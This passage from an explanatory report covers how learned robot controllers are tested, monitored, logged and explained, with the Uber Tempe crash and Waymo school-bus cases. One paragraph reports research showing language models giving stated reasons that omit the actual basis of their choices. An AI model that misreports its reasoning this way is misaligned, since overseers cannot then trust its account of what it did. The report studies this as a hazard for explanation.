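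| Situation | Share of real trips | Share of trials | Weight | Events | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking frame at a doorway | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 4 in 500 | 4 × 0.002/1,000 = 8 in a million |
| Everything else | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 0 in 500 | 0 |

The estimated rate is 8 in a million trips. The hospital would need about 500,000 trips to see four such events in ordinary operation, which would take its robot more than 40 years.

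The estimate depends on the accuracy of the figure of one trip in 1,000. If people with walking frames come out in front of the robot on one trip in 250, the rate is 32 in a million. The trials also provide little evidence about other dangers. A single event in the second row would have added about 2,000 in a million, which is 250 times the whole estimate, and 500 trials without such an event can't rule out a rate of that size.

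Testers must also run some trials in every situation where the event could happen. If they never test on wet floors, weighting the results can't account for the breaches that would have happened there.

Importance sampling becomes harder to use when a trip consists of many small events, because the trip's weight is the product of every event's ratio of real probability to test probability. If testers make 50 events 1.5 times as likely, a trip on which all 50 occur has a weight of less than two in a billion, while a trip with few of them can have a very large weight. One unusual trial may then determine the whole estimate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* reports that such variance can make the method severely inefficient in complex scenarios.

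Feng and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving most of the traffic alone. Their simulated cars drove as people do in recorded traffic, except that selected cars at selected moments made a hostile manoeuvre with a known probability. On a simulated two-lane motorway, this raised the crash rate about 20,000-fold, from 1.58 in 10 million tests to 3.21 in 1,000. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash matched those in normal traffic to within the precision of the tests. The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

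| Setting | With normal traffic | With trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated motorway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

These are large reductions, but the researchers checked their estimates against simulated normal traffic, not against crashes on real roads. The estimates matched, which shows that the weighting works but not how realistic the simulated traffic was. Even on the test tracks, the other cars were virtual. The tests varied only the traffic and the road layout, not the weather. A hospital that wanted to use this method would first have to record how people move through its corridors.

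### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Testers can sometimes predict which conditions will cause trouble without running the robot in them. In *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues start with photographs from the robot's normal work. An image generator changes one thing in them, such as the lighting, the background or the number of people nearby, and a second AI model checks the result. The researchers then feed the edited photographs to the robot's controller and measure how far its internal representation of each one is from its representations of normal photographs.

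A photograph counts as abnormal if the distance exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the share of abnormal photographs under normal conditions equals the controller's known failure rate. For a controller that succeeds 65% of the time, 35% of photographs taken under normal conditions would count as abnormal. If 90% of photographs count as abnormal after a change, the predicted success rate is 10%.

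Majumdar and colleagues tested their predictions in more than 500 physical trials, using two controllers for a robot arm and twelve changed conditions. On average, the predicted success rates were off by 10 percentage points for one controller and 19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that raising or lowering the table would harm performance more than having a person stand near it, although an engineer could easily have expected the opposite. In the physical trials, changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one controller's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference.

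Predictions with an average error of 10 or 19 points are far too inaccurate to estimate a breach rate of 0.1%, but they are accurate enough to show where to test first. They also help developers decide what training data to collect. When the researchers gathered more data in the three conditions with the worst predictions, the controller's success rate in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

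### Simulated robots and real ones

In a conventional simulator, programmers specify the shapes of objects and the laws of physics. Chur and colleagues report that friction, deformation, worn parts and sensor errors are still hard to simulate this way, and that modelling how people move is often infeasible. The same simulation can also give different results on different computers.

A newer kind of simulator learns from video. It takes the current camera images and the controller's next command, and generates the images the cameras would probably record next. The controller responds to these with another command, and the cycle repeats. Testers don't have to model every object by hand, and they can add a new one by editing the first image.

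In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) report an early test in which such a simulator ranked controllers correctly. The simulator reproduced the movements of robot arms well, but it reproduced how objects respond to touch less accurately.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared simulated results with more than 1,600 physical trials of a two-armed robot in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They ran eight versions of a controller on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also predicted which changes would most worsen the best version's performance. Extra objects on the table had the least effect, a new background had more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up had the most.

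The researchers then used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. When they told the simulated robot to quickly grab a red block, its gripper touched a person's hand. When they told it to close a laptop, it closed it with a pair of scissors still inside. Both behaviours also occurred when they recreated the scenes with real props. This is good evidence that a video simulator can reveal hazards that would be risky to look for with a real robot. The researchers give examples but no rate, so it is unclear how many simulated hazards would be false alarms. Each simulated run also lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared out of nowhere.

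In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) simulated robots for 30 seconds at a time. They took starting images from RoboArena, the comparison of controllers across seven institutions, and generated 4,186 runs with eight of its controllers. An AI model scored each run from 0 to 5, so a run could get partial credit if, for example, a simulation error made an object vanish halfway through. The simulated scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real ones. Scoring only success or failure made the simulated ranking less accurate.

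Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a nuclear facility and a spacecraft. The controllers' scores in these scenes again correlated highly (0.970) with the same RoboArena results, which came from ordinary rooms. The correlation shows that the controllers' ranking hardly changed in the edited scenes, but not how well any of them would work in a real nuclear facility.

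A high correlation between simulated and real success rates does not show that the simulated rates are accurate. If three controllers succeed on 40%, 50% and 60% of simulated trials but on 60%, 70% and 80% of real ones, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every simulated figure is 20 points too low. The errors do not always go in the same direction. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations, in tests of four tasks with 20 starting arrangements each, but its simulated scores were slightly too high. A developer choosing between controllers may need only the ranking, but a hospital needs to know how often one particular robot breaks its limits.

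Some simulators don't even rank controllers well. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports that nearly all the controllers it tested succeeded 90% to 95% of the time in Libero, a popular simulated benchmark, although they ranged from poor to good in reality. It also found that open-source video models were not yet reliable enough for varied scenes, but its own simulated environments did rank controllers accurately. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar controllers may misrank one that gets into new situations or exploits an error in the simulation. This matters particularly for rare behaviour, which often begins in situations that the simulator's training data hardly covers.

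Testers can correct a simulator's average error by running some of the same trials in the real world. Suppose the hospital robot calls for help on 2% of 10,000 simulated trips. The hospital repeats 200 of those trips, chosen at random, in its real corridors. The robot calls for help on 5% of them, compared with 3% of the same 200 in simulation. Adding this difference of 2 percentage points to the original 2% gives a corrected estimate of 4%. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used this approach to calculate valid confidence intervals for robot arms. It reduced the number of physical trials needed by 20% to 25%, though in one case they describe, the simulator was too inaccurate to reduce the number at all.

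The correction limits what testers can learn about rare breaches. If the robot breaks no limit in any of the 200 real trips, they still can't rule out a breach rate of 1%, and more simulated trips won't change that.

### From the simulator to the ward

*Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (Rueß, 2022) warns that machines may show unexpected and even emergent behaviour when developers move them from virtual training into the physical world. Developers can limit the harm by making the move in stages. A review of surgical robots, *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, uses a five-level scale: simulation only, limited laboratory tests, diverse laboratory tests, limited real use and diverse real use. It roughly estimates that 65% to 70% of the research has stayed in simulation and that less than 2% has reached the highest level.

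The hospital could begin with dummies in a basement corridor, then use staff who know about the test. Next, it could let the robot work on one ward with an attendant who can stop it, and finally throughout the building. The hospital should write down beforehand what the robot must achieve to reach the next stage, such as 300 trips without a breach. Trips in the basement are weak evidence about the ward, because people on the ward behave differently.

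Between stages, engineers can run a new version of the controller on recordings from real trips and see where its commands differ from the old version's. This is safe and cheap, but a recording can't show how people would have reacted if the robot had moved differently.

Staged trials still expose people to a machine whose behaviour nobody fully knows. Schiaffonati applies to such trials 16 ethical conditions that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel developed for experimental technologies. For example, experimenters should first use every other reasonable way of learning about the risks, and should be able to stop the trial at any time. The people involved should be informed and able to withdraw. A patient being wheeled to radiology can't easily withdraw from a trial in the corridor, which is a good reason to keep the early stages away from patients.

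### Which methods robot testers use

Chur and colleagues examined 247 papers on testing robots and compared them with the techniques in general software-testing standards. They counted the papers that focused on each way of designing tests:

| Technique | Where the tests come from | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box testing | The robot's specified or visible behaviour | 47 |
| Field-based testing | The place where the robot works | 41 |
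| Fuzz testing | Large numbers of random or altered inputs | 8 |
| White-box testing | The program's internal structure | 2 |
| Experience-based testing | The tester's knowledge and intuition | 1 |

Scenario-based testing accounts for 16 of the 47 black-box papers. Among papers on the test environment, 43 concern simulation and 13 concern real-world testing.

White-box testing typically checks whether the tests have run every line or branch of a program. This reveals little about a learned controller, because a neural network usually runs the same code for every input and its behaviour depends on its internal numbers. The check is more useful for the ordinary software around the controller, such as emergency-stop code, where an untested branch may contain a serious mistake.

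Chur and colleagues found no robotics papers on boundary value analysis, which is a more surprising gap. This method tests just inside and just outside each limit. For the hospital robot, testers would try slopes of 2.9% and 3.1%, and groups of six and seven people. These tests are cheap and would show whether the robot detects that it is leaving its domain. Companies may be running such tests without publishing them, however, and the survey counts only publications.

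Chur and colleagues also describe how hard it is to decide what result would be correct, which software engineers call the oracle problem. A robot can often respond to a situation in several acceptable ways. In property-based testing, testers don't have to choose one, because they check conditions that must always hold, such as a maximum speed. The hospital robot's stated bounds can serve as these conditions. In metamorphic testing, testers compare related runs. If they mirror a simulated corridor from left to right, for example, they might expect the robot's distance from people to stay roughly the same, even if they can't say what its path should be.

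### Exploring before predicting

Schiaffonati, partly together with Francesco Amigoni, argues that roboticists often need an alternative to the controlled experiment, in which the researcher decides in advance which factors to vary and which to hold constant. Designers of autonomous robots frequently can't make these choices because they don't yet know which features of the environment will matter. Schiaffonati gives the example of a robot that has to drive from one place to another past obstacles its designers did not model. If the obstacles are round, the robot may misjudge what it perceives, choose a bad detour or fail to carry out a good one, and the designers can hardly say beforehand which will happen.

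She calls this severe uncertainty, meaning incomplete knowledge that is hard to express even as probabilities. To address it, she proposes explorative experiments, in which designers put the robot in a realistic environment, observe what it can and can't do, and use the results to improve it. Designers gradually gain control over the relevant factors during the experiment.

Explorative experiments seem to conflict with the demand that makers write down their predictions before testing. A defender of such experiments can say that a maker who must state a rate under severe uncertainty will invent one. Written predictions can also narrow testers' attention. Someone who checks only distance and speed may never notice that the robot follows people through fire doors.

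Schiaffonati's own account supports writing predictions down before testing. She notes that the people who test a robot are often the people who designed it, so nobody can guarantee their independence. Without a written prediction, they can easily describe whatever the robot did as roughly what they had in mind. She also says that explorative experiments test whether a robot meets its desired specifications, and designers have to know at least some of these in advance. Some predictions don't need a probability. For example, the maker can promise that the robot will never exceed 1 m/s without knowing how often it will meet a round obstacle.

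Pilot trials largely remove the conflict for the hospital, because testers can return to the same corridors a month later and test the written prediction. A robot that searches collapsed buildings may never encounter the same conditions twice. Its maker can still state limits on what the robot itself will do, but a stated rate of finding victims would be little more than a guess.

### What a proof can show

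Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system has a certain property for every input in a given range. For example, one unit of a neural network might calculate 2x − y and output the result, or zero if the result is negative. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, the output is at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and at most 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. These bounds hold for infinitely many inputs, and no trials are needed to establish them. A verification program can calculate such bounds for a whole network, layer by layer. It might prove that small changes in a particular set of scanner readings can't change the speed command by more than 0.1 m/s. This would rule out the sudden braking in front of a trolley that stands two centimetres further out than before.

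The calculated ranges tend to become too wide because the simplest method does not track how values depend on one another. If x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but the method gives a range from −1 to 1. After many layers, the program may be able to prove only that the speed command lies between −50 and 50 m/s. Exact methods avoid this by treating the case where a unit outputs zero separately from the case where it does not. With 300 units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these cases, and even programs that skip most of them can take too long on a large network. Feng and colleagues consider formal methods critical for trustworthy AI but say that several major challenges remain.

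Proofs are much easier for the ordinary code around a controller than for the network inside it. If one line of code reduces every speed command above 1 m/s to 1 m/s, the command can't exceed that limit, whatever the network calculates. Whether the robot stays within the limit on a slope depends on its motors and brakes, which engineers have to model or test.

The promise to keep 0.5 m away from people is false as written. If someone steps out of a doorway 40 cm from the moving robot, the robot has broken its limit before it can react. Engineers can find such cases with reachability analysis, which calculates every position that the robot and the people around it could reach in the next moment, given assumptions about braking and walking speed. The maker could instead promise that the robot will start to brake within 0.2 seconds whenever its sensors detect a person less than 1 m away. Engineers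 may be able to prove this, because it depends only on the robot.

Such a proof covers only what the robot does once it has detected a person. To prove that the robot detects every person, someone would have to define mathematically which camera images contain one. The definition would have to include an image of a leg in plaster on a stool but exclude one of an empty stool, and nobody knows how to write it, so the hospital still needs trials to find out how often the robot fails to detect someone.

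## How is unpredicted behaviour noticed, recorded and explained?

Trials and proofs will miss some failures, which will appear only once the hospital's robot is at work. Somebody then has to notice the behaviour, reconstruct it from the robot's records and find out why it happened. The Zurich schema relies on people doing this well. If nobody notices a robot's unexpected behaviour, the robot keeps the clean record that earns it a green rating. Behaviour can be rated amber only if people could explain it with hindsight.

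### Noticing that something is wrong

Breaches of the robot's speed limit are easy to notice because a sensor on the wheels measures its speed. The distance limit is harder to monitor because the robot measures distance with the same scanner and cameras it steers by. If it fails to detect a leg in plaster resting on a stool, its log will show an empty stool and no breach. The hospital can discover the error only from a source outside the robot, such as a nurse's report or a ceiling camera.

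School buses in Austin that Waymo's robotaxis passed illegally provided a record independent of the company. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the bus in one incident had cameras that film any vehicle passing its extended stop arm. Such recordings let a school district count violations without relying on the company. A regulator can also infer from one event that there have probably been others. NHTSA did so when it opened its investigation in October 2025, judging it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

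Engineers can also add a failure detector, a program that runs alongside the learned controller and raises an alarm when something seems to be going wrong. The alarm might make the robot stop and call a porter. Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), presents Sentinel, a system that combines two detectors and needs no examples of failures.

One of Sentinel's detectors checks for erratic behaviour. Many learned controllers plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the start of it, then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the hospital robot's plan puts it to the left of a trolley in two seconds' time, and its next plan puts it to the right, the plans are inconsistent. A single change like this can be harmless, because a controller that chooses partly at random may give both sides the same probability. Sentinel therefore measures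 how far the whole range of plans the controller could have produced has shifted from one moment to the next.

A robot can also fail while its plans stay consistent, for example by pushing steadily against a closed fire door. To catch such failures, Sentinel passes images of the robot at work to a vision-language model (an AI model that can answer questions about pictures), which assesses whether the robot is making progress on the task. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), which introduced Sentinel, reports that the two detectors together found 18% more failures than either found alone.

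Developers disagree about whether a detector should learn from failures. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses only successful runs and looks for situations and movements that differ from them. *SAFE* (Gu and colleagues, 2025) also learns from failed runs, using the internal activity of large pretrained robot controllers, and its developers tested it on tasks outside its training data. A maker can use the first method before the robot has ever failed. The second can learn what failure looks like, but a robot that breaks its limits on one trip in 10,000 provides very few examples.

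### Where to set the alarm

A detector produces a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets this threshold from good runs, without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed.

Suppose the hospital has records of 199 trips that went well, and wants false alarms on at most 5% of good trips. For each trip, the testers note the highest score the detector produced at any moment. They sort the 199 scores and use the 190th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n good runs and a false-alarm limit of α, the threshold is the score with rank

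k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the hospital, this is 200 × 0.95 = 190.

This works because, if the next good trip comes from the same conditions as the previous 199, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200 among all the scores. It sets off the alarm only if it ranks among the ten highest, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

The testers set the threshold using the highest score from each whole trip. If they instead chose a threshold that 5% of individual readings exceed, nearly every trip would set off an alarm, because a detector that takes five readings a second produces 900 readings in a three-minute trip.

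The number of good runs limits how rare the hospital can make false alarms. With 199 good runs, the strictest threshold is the highest score, which corresponds to a limit of 0.5%. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 good runs. The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 199 good runs the hospital might have collected. For the set it has, the long-run rate will usually be between about 2.5% and 8%.

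At 1,000 trips a month, a 5% limit means about 50 false alarms, more than the 30 calls the porters can answer. The hospital could raise the threshold to the 198th smallest score, for a limit of 1% and about ten false alarms a month. The higher threshold would also miss more real failures.

### Missed failures

The guarantee covers only false alarms. It would hold even for a detector that scored trips at random, which would raise an alarm on 5% of good trips and only 5% of failures.

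Testers need examples of failures to measure how many a detector misses, and they usually have to stage them. A detector that catches all 20 staged failures could still miss up to 14% of failures of that kind, by the same formula that applies to 20 clean trips. Testers also learn little from those 20 successes about how well the detector catches other kinds of failure.

When failures are rare, most of the alarms will be false even if the detector is good. Suppose it catches 80% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 5%:

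| Trips that fail, out of 1,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | About two in three |
| 10 | 8 | 50 | About one in seven |
| 1 | 0.8 | 50 | About one in 60 |

Porters who have to answer 60 alarms to find one real failure will soon stop hurrying.

Conformal prediction also assumes that the next trip resembles the 199 good ones. If the hospital lays a new floor, this may no longer be true, and the false-alarm rate could rise far above 5%. The extra alarms would be a nuisance, but they would show that conditions had changed. An unfamiliar situation that gets an ordinary score is more dangerous. For example, a controller that treats a leg in plaster as background will plan a smooth and consistent path into the patient's foot, and a detector that looks for inconsistent plans will not flag it.

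Some of the 199 trips counted as good may also have included bad behaviour. If the robot came too close to someone on a few of them and nobody noticed, those trips may have had the highest scores. They would then raise the threshold, and the detector would miss the behaviour it should catch.

### Behaviour recorders

Finding out what happened before an alarm requires a behaviour recorder, a protected log of what the robot sensed, decided and did. The Zurich schema has a separate criterion for these recorders. Christen and colleagues ask whether the recorder stores data on the robot's major activities, whether people could use the data to reconstruct an incident and identify who was responsible, and whether rules determine who may access it. The criterion has more weight when liability risks are higher and when incidents are more likely to raise serious ethical problems.

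A robot gets a green rating if its recorder stores the relevant data safely and securely, under a plan that covers all relevant cases. It gets amber if there are doubts about whether the recorder stores that data, or if there are risks to privacy or security. It gets red if the recorder is missing or badly secured, and grey if the robot works under constraints that make a recorder impossible.

The evaluator also has to check whether the stored variables determine the robot's behaviour, or whether "emergent behavior can emerge that is not captured by the data". This can easily happen. For example, when two hospital robots meet in front of a lift and keep backing away from each other, each robot's log shows it correctly giving way each time. An engineer who has only one log will find nothing wrong. To see the pattern, the engineer has to compare both logs, and the two clocks must agree to within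 a fraction of a second.

Christen and colleagues recommend staging possible accidents and then reconstructing them from the data. The hospital could film a near miss with a dummy, give the robot's log to an engineer who was not there, and compare the engineer's account with the film. If the engineer can't work out where the dummy was, the log lacks information that would be needed to explain a real injury.

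Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka similarly propose in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant data on the robot's internal state. They call it ethical because they consider it essential for holding people to account after an accident. Flight recorders are useful partly because independent investigators read them, so a robot's log is less useful for accountability if only the maker can open it.

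The recording rules for vehicles are narrower. UN Regulation No. 157, on cars that can keep their lane by themselves, requires a log of events such as the driver switching the system on or off, the system asking the driver to take over, and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. This log mainly helps to establish whether the driver or the system was driving. Conventional crash recorders store data such as speed and braking for a short period around a collision, and a US rule of December 2024 lengthened the period before the crash from 5 seconds to 20. Neither record would explain why a robotaxi drove past a school bus, and without a collision the crash recorder would normally store nothing. The data that the EU's Machinery Regulation requires for some robots would explain more, because they cover safety-related decisions, but the maker has to keep them for only a year.

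### What a learned controller's log needs

Engineers can often reconstruct the behaviour of hand-written software from a short list of events, because they can read the rules that connect them. For a learned controller, they usually have to run the controller again on the same inputs. A log for this purpose needs much more:

| Entry | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, with exact times | Engineers see only the controller's interpretation of the scene. If it treated a leg as background, the leg is missing. |
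| Version of the software, the settings and the map | The replay tests a different robot. |
| The controller's internal memory | The same view of a corridor may lead to a different command. |
| Random seed (the number from which a computer generates its random choices) | Nobody can repeat a choice that depended on chance. |
| Alternatives and their scores | Engineers can't tell whether the robot only just chose to brake or whether nothing else came close. |
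| Commands, and the movements that followed | A bad command looks the same as a slipping wheel. |
| Messages from people and other machines | A remote operator's mistake looks like the controller's. |

Some controllers turn sensor readings directly into a command without scoring alternatives. With these, an engineer can at most run the controller repeatedly to see what else it might have done.

Raw sensor data take up a lot of space. If the hospital robot has four cameras that each record ten 0.2-megabyte images a second, it produces 8 megabytes a second. A six-minute trip fills almost 3 gigabytes, and a month of 1,000 trips almost 3 terabytes. A maker may therefore overwrite the data continuously and save only the minutes around a trigger, such as a collision or hard braking. But a robot that follows someone through a fire door sets off neither trigger, so the recording is overwritten before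 anyone asks for it. To catch such behaviour, the hospital could also save a random one in every 100 trips in full. It would then have to protect the recordings, since they show patients.

### Why a replay may turn out differently

Even with a complete log, the replayed controller may act differently from the robot, partly because of rounding. Computers store most fractions inexactly, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In the usual number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The processors that run neural networks split up long sums and may not combine the parts in the same order every time. These tiny differences normally don't matter, but they can change the outcome if passing on the left and passing on the right have almost the same score.

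Timing can matter more. If the robot's processor was busy, a camera image may have reached the controller a few hundredths of a second late, after the controller had calculated its next command. In the replay on an idle office computer, the image arrives on time, so the controller may calculate a different command.

Once the replayed controller gives a command that differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer matches what the robot would see. The recorded images show the corridor from the robot's original path, but the new command would have taken it somewhere else.

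Engineers should therefore replay an event many times. If the robot brakes in 30 of 100 replays, chance probably played a part, and the engineers can estimate roughly how large a part. If it never brakes, the log probably lacks something that affected the robot's behaviour.

### When is behaviour well explained?

The schema's amber rating requires a good explanation but includes no test of whether an explanation is good. Hindsight can make an explanation look better than it is. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told the ending rated it as more likely than the others did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

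An engineer who knows that the robot braked will search the recording for a reason. Nearly every recording of a hospital corridor contains one, such as a reflection, a flickering lamp or a nurse stepping out of a room. The engineer's explanation may be true, but fitting the event is only weak evidence for it, because a different explanation would have fitted too.

A stricter test is whether the explanation predicts new cases, and the most useful experiments are those in which rival explanations predict different results. If a reflection in the polished floor made the robot brake, it should also brake in other places where the floor shines, and it should stop braking when a mat covers the spot. The engineers should write these predictions down before testing them. Suppose the robot brakes on 14 of 20 runs over the bare floor and on one of 20 with the mat. This supports the reflection as the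 cause and counts against the flickering lamp, which the mat does not affect.

A repair based on the explanation should also stop the behaviour. If the robot braked for no visible reason on 5 of every 1,000 trips before the repair, about 600 trips without such braking, which it completes in under three weeks, would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. If the behaviour occurred on one trip in 10,000, the same evidence would take 30,000 trips, or two and a half years. To test a repair for such rare behaviour, engineers have to recreate the situation, which they can do only if they know what triggered it.

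Stopping the behaviour isn't enough to confirm an explanation, because a maker who halves the robot's speed everywhere may well eliminate the hard braking without knowing its cause. A repair may also fail because it was badly made, even though the explanation is correct. An explanation that passes both tests should count as good, while the evaluator should treat one that has passed neither as a hypothesis.

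### Searching for the cause

Engineers can test a possible cause by editing a recording. They delete the reflection from the scanner data and replay the trip. If the robot no longer brakes, the reflection was necessary for the braking. They can then copy the reflection into recordings of uneventful trips. If the robot brakes there too, the reflection is enough to cause braking. These tests take little effort, but if the lamp and the reflection would each have made the robot brake, removing only one changes nothing, and the engineers may miss both causes. An edited recording may also look unlike anything a real scanner produces, so the controller may react to the editing itself.

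Engineers can also look for the cause in the training data. Agia describes a framework that traces a robot's successes and failures to the demonstrations that influenced them most. It uses influence functions, which estimate how the trained controller would change if a particular demonstration counted slightly less in training. Retraining the controller without each demonstration in turn would be more direct but would take far too long. If the hospital robot cuts corners too closely, engineers might use the method to trace the problem to 40 recordings by one hurried driver. They can then check this explanation by removing those recordings, retraining the controller and counting how often the robot still cuts corners.

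*CUPID* (2025), the paper that introduced this framework, reports that less than a third of the training data, chosen this way, could be enough to match the best results on a simulated benchmark. This is good evidence that the method identifies influential demonstrations. But it can't rank demonstrations that don't exist, and the robot hits the leg on the stool because its training data contained hardly any legs in that position.

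This approach also requires access to the training data. One criterion in the Zurich schema is whether operators have this access, and it carries more weight the more a system can learn. A robot is rated green if the data are available and can be used to explain what it learned, and red if its learning cannot be reproduced. Christen and colleagues accept that national security may sometimes prevent access. Commercial secrecy is probably a more common obstacle for a hospital.

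Other tools produce explanations that look convincing but may have little to do with the cause. Heat maps, for example, colour the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a neural network most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the internal numbers of trained networks with random ones, which erased what the networks had learned. Some popular methods still produced much the same heat maps. These maps mostly showed the edges of objects, which people readily accept as what influenced the network.

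A robot built on a language model may also give its reasons in words. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged sample questions so that the correct answer was always option A. After seeing these samples, language models chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but they gave other reasons for the choice and rarely mentioned the pattern. Engineers can therefore treat a robot's stated reason as a hypothesis to test.

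### The death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* records that the automated system was in control, with an operator in the driver's seat, and that the road was dry and lit by street lamps.

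*Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, reports the NTSB's finding that the car's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. A car travelling at 40 mph covers about 100 m in 5.6 seconds.

Uber's software changed its classification of her several times. According to *Blind Spot*, a summary of the investigation, it reset its tracking each time, discarding the earlier positions that could have shown she was moving sideways into the road. At 1.5 seconds before the impact, it planned to steer around her as if she were standing still. A moment later it classified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned that plan.

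Smart Cities Dive reports that the system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 21 m away. A car braking hard from 40 mph needs roughly 23 m to stop, so immediate full braking would at least have made the impact much slower. But Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they were known to behave erratically, and the car only began to slow down gradually. The system alerted the operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, about a second later.

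The developers could have predicted part of this, because they knew that the car would not brake hard in an emergency and relied on the operator to do so. The effect of the repeated resets seems to have surprised them. Smart Cities Dive also reports that the software was not designed to expect pedestrians outside a crossing, although people commonly cross city roads elsewhere.

This explanation is unusually good. Investigators could describe the last seconds in tenths of a second because the car had stored its classifications and plans as well as its speed. The explanation also predicts that any object the software kept reclassifying, such as someone pushing a loaded shopping trolley, would have caused the same error. Engineers could have tested this on a closed track.

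The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started to brake more than four seconds before the impact. The car would then have had more than 70 m, an ample distance to brake. But Uber had made the changes after studying this very crash, so success on the same recording was to be expected. Success in situations the developers had not seen would have been more convincing. Uber sold its self-driving unit at the end of 2020, so there is little evidence from later use.

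A full explanation of the crash has to cover why no person prevented it, as well as what the software did. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Fortune also reports that the unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Better tracking would have saved Herzberg, but preventing a crash after the next software error would still have depended on one person staying alert through hours in which almost nothing happened.

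### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's explanation of why its cars drove past stopped school buses is similarly specific: after a software release of August 2025, a waiting car could wrongly conclude that it was in the bus's way. The dates come mainly from the recall report that Waymo submitted to NHTSA:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
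| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm is back in |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a repair without waiting for its next regular release |
| 5–17 November | All affected cars receive the repair |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin |
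| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate |

Waymo found the September case, which did not lead to a traffic citation, through its own monitoring. The company therefore had its first example more than three weeks before the federal investigation began. Its engineers identified the cause in October.

The repair stopped the software from prioritising getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. The same update included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses. Combining the changes is sensible engineering, but it makes the explanation harder to test. If the violations had ended, nobody outside Waymo could have told which change was responsible.

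The violations continued, although the first reports were ambiguous. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) describes five more incidents that the Austin school district reported for November. Some may have involved cars without the repair, which did not reach every car until 17 November. All 12 citations in Waymo's recall report also date from before 17 November.

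The case of 12 January leaves no such doubt. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, compared with 19 in its letter to Waymo before the recall.

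In January the car stopped as it should have, then moved off because of a person's mistaken answer. Because the cause was different, this case doesn't show that Waymo's explanation of the autumn cases was wrong, but that explanation covered only one of the ways a Waymo car could end up passing a school bus. The case also shows why a log has to include messages from people, since an engineer who had only the camera images and the car's movements would probably have blamed the controller.

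In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says most of the incidents NHTSA identified took place after Waymo finished the repair.

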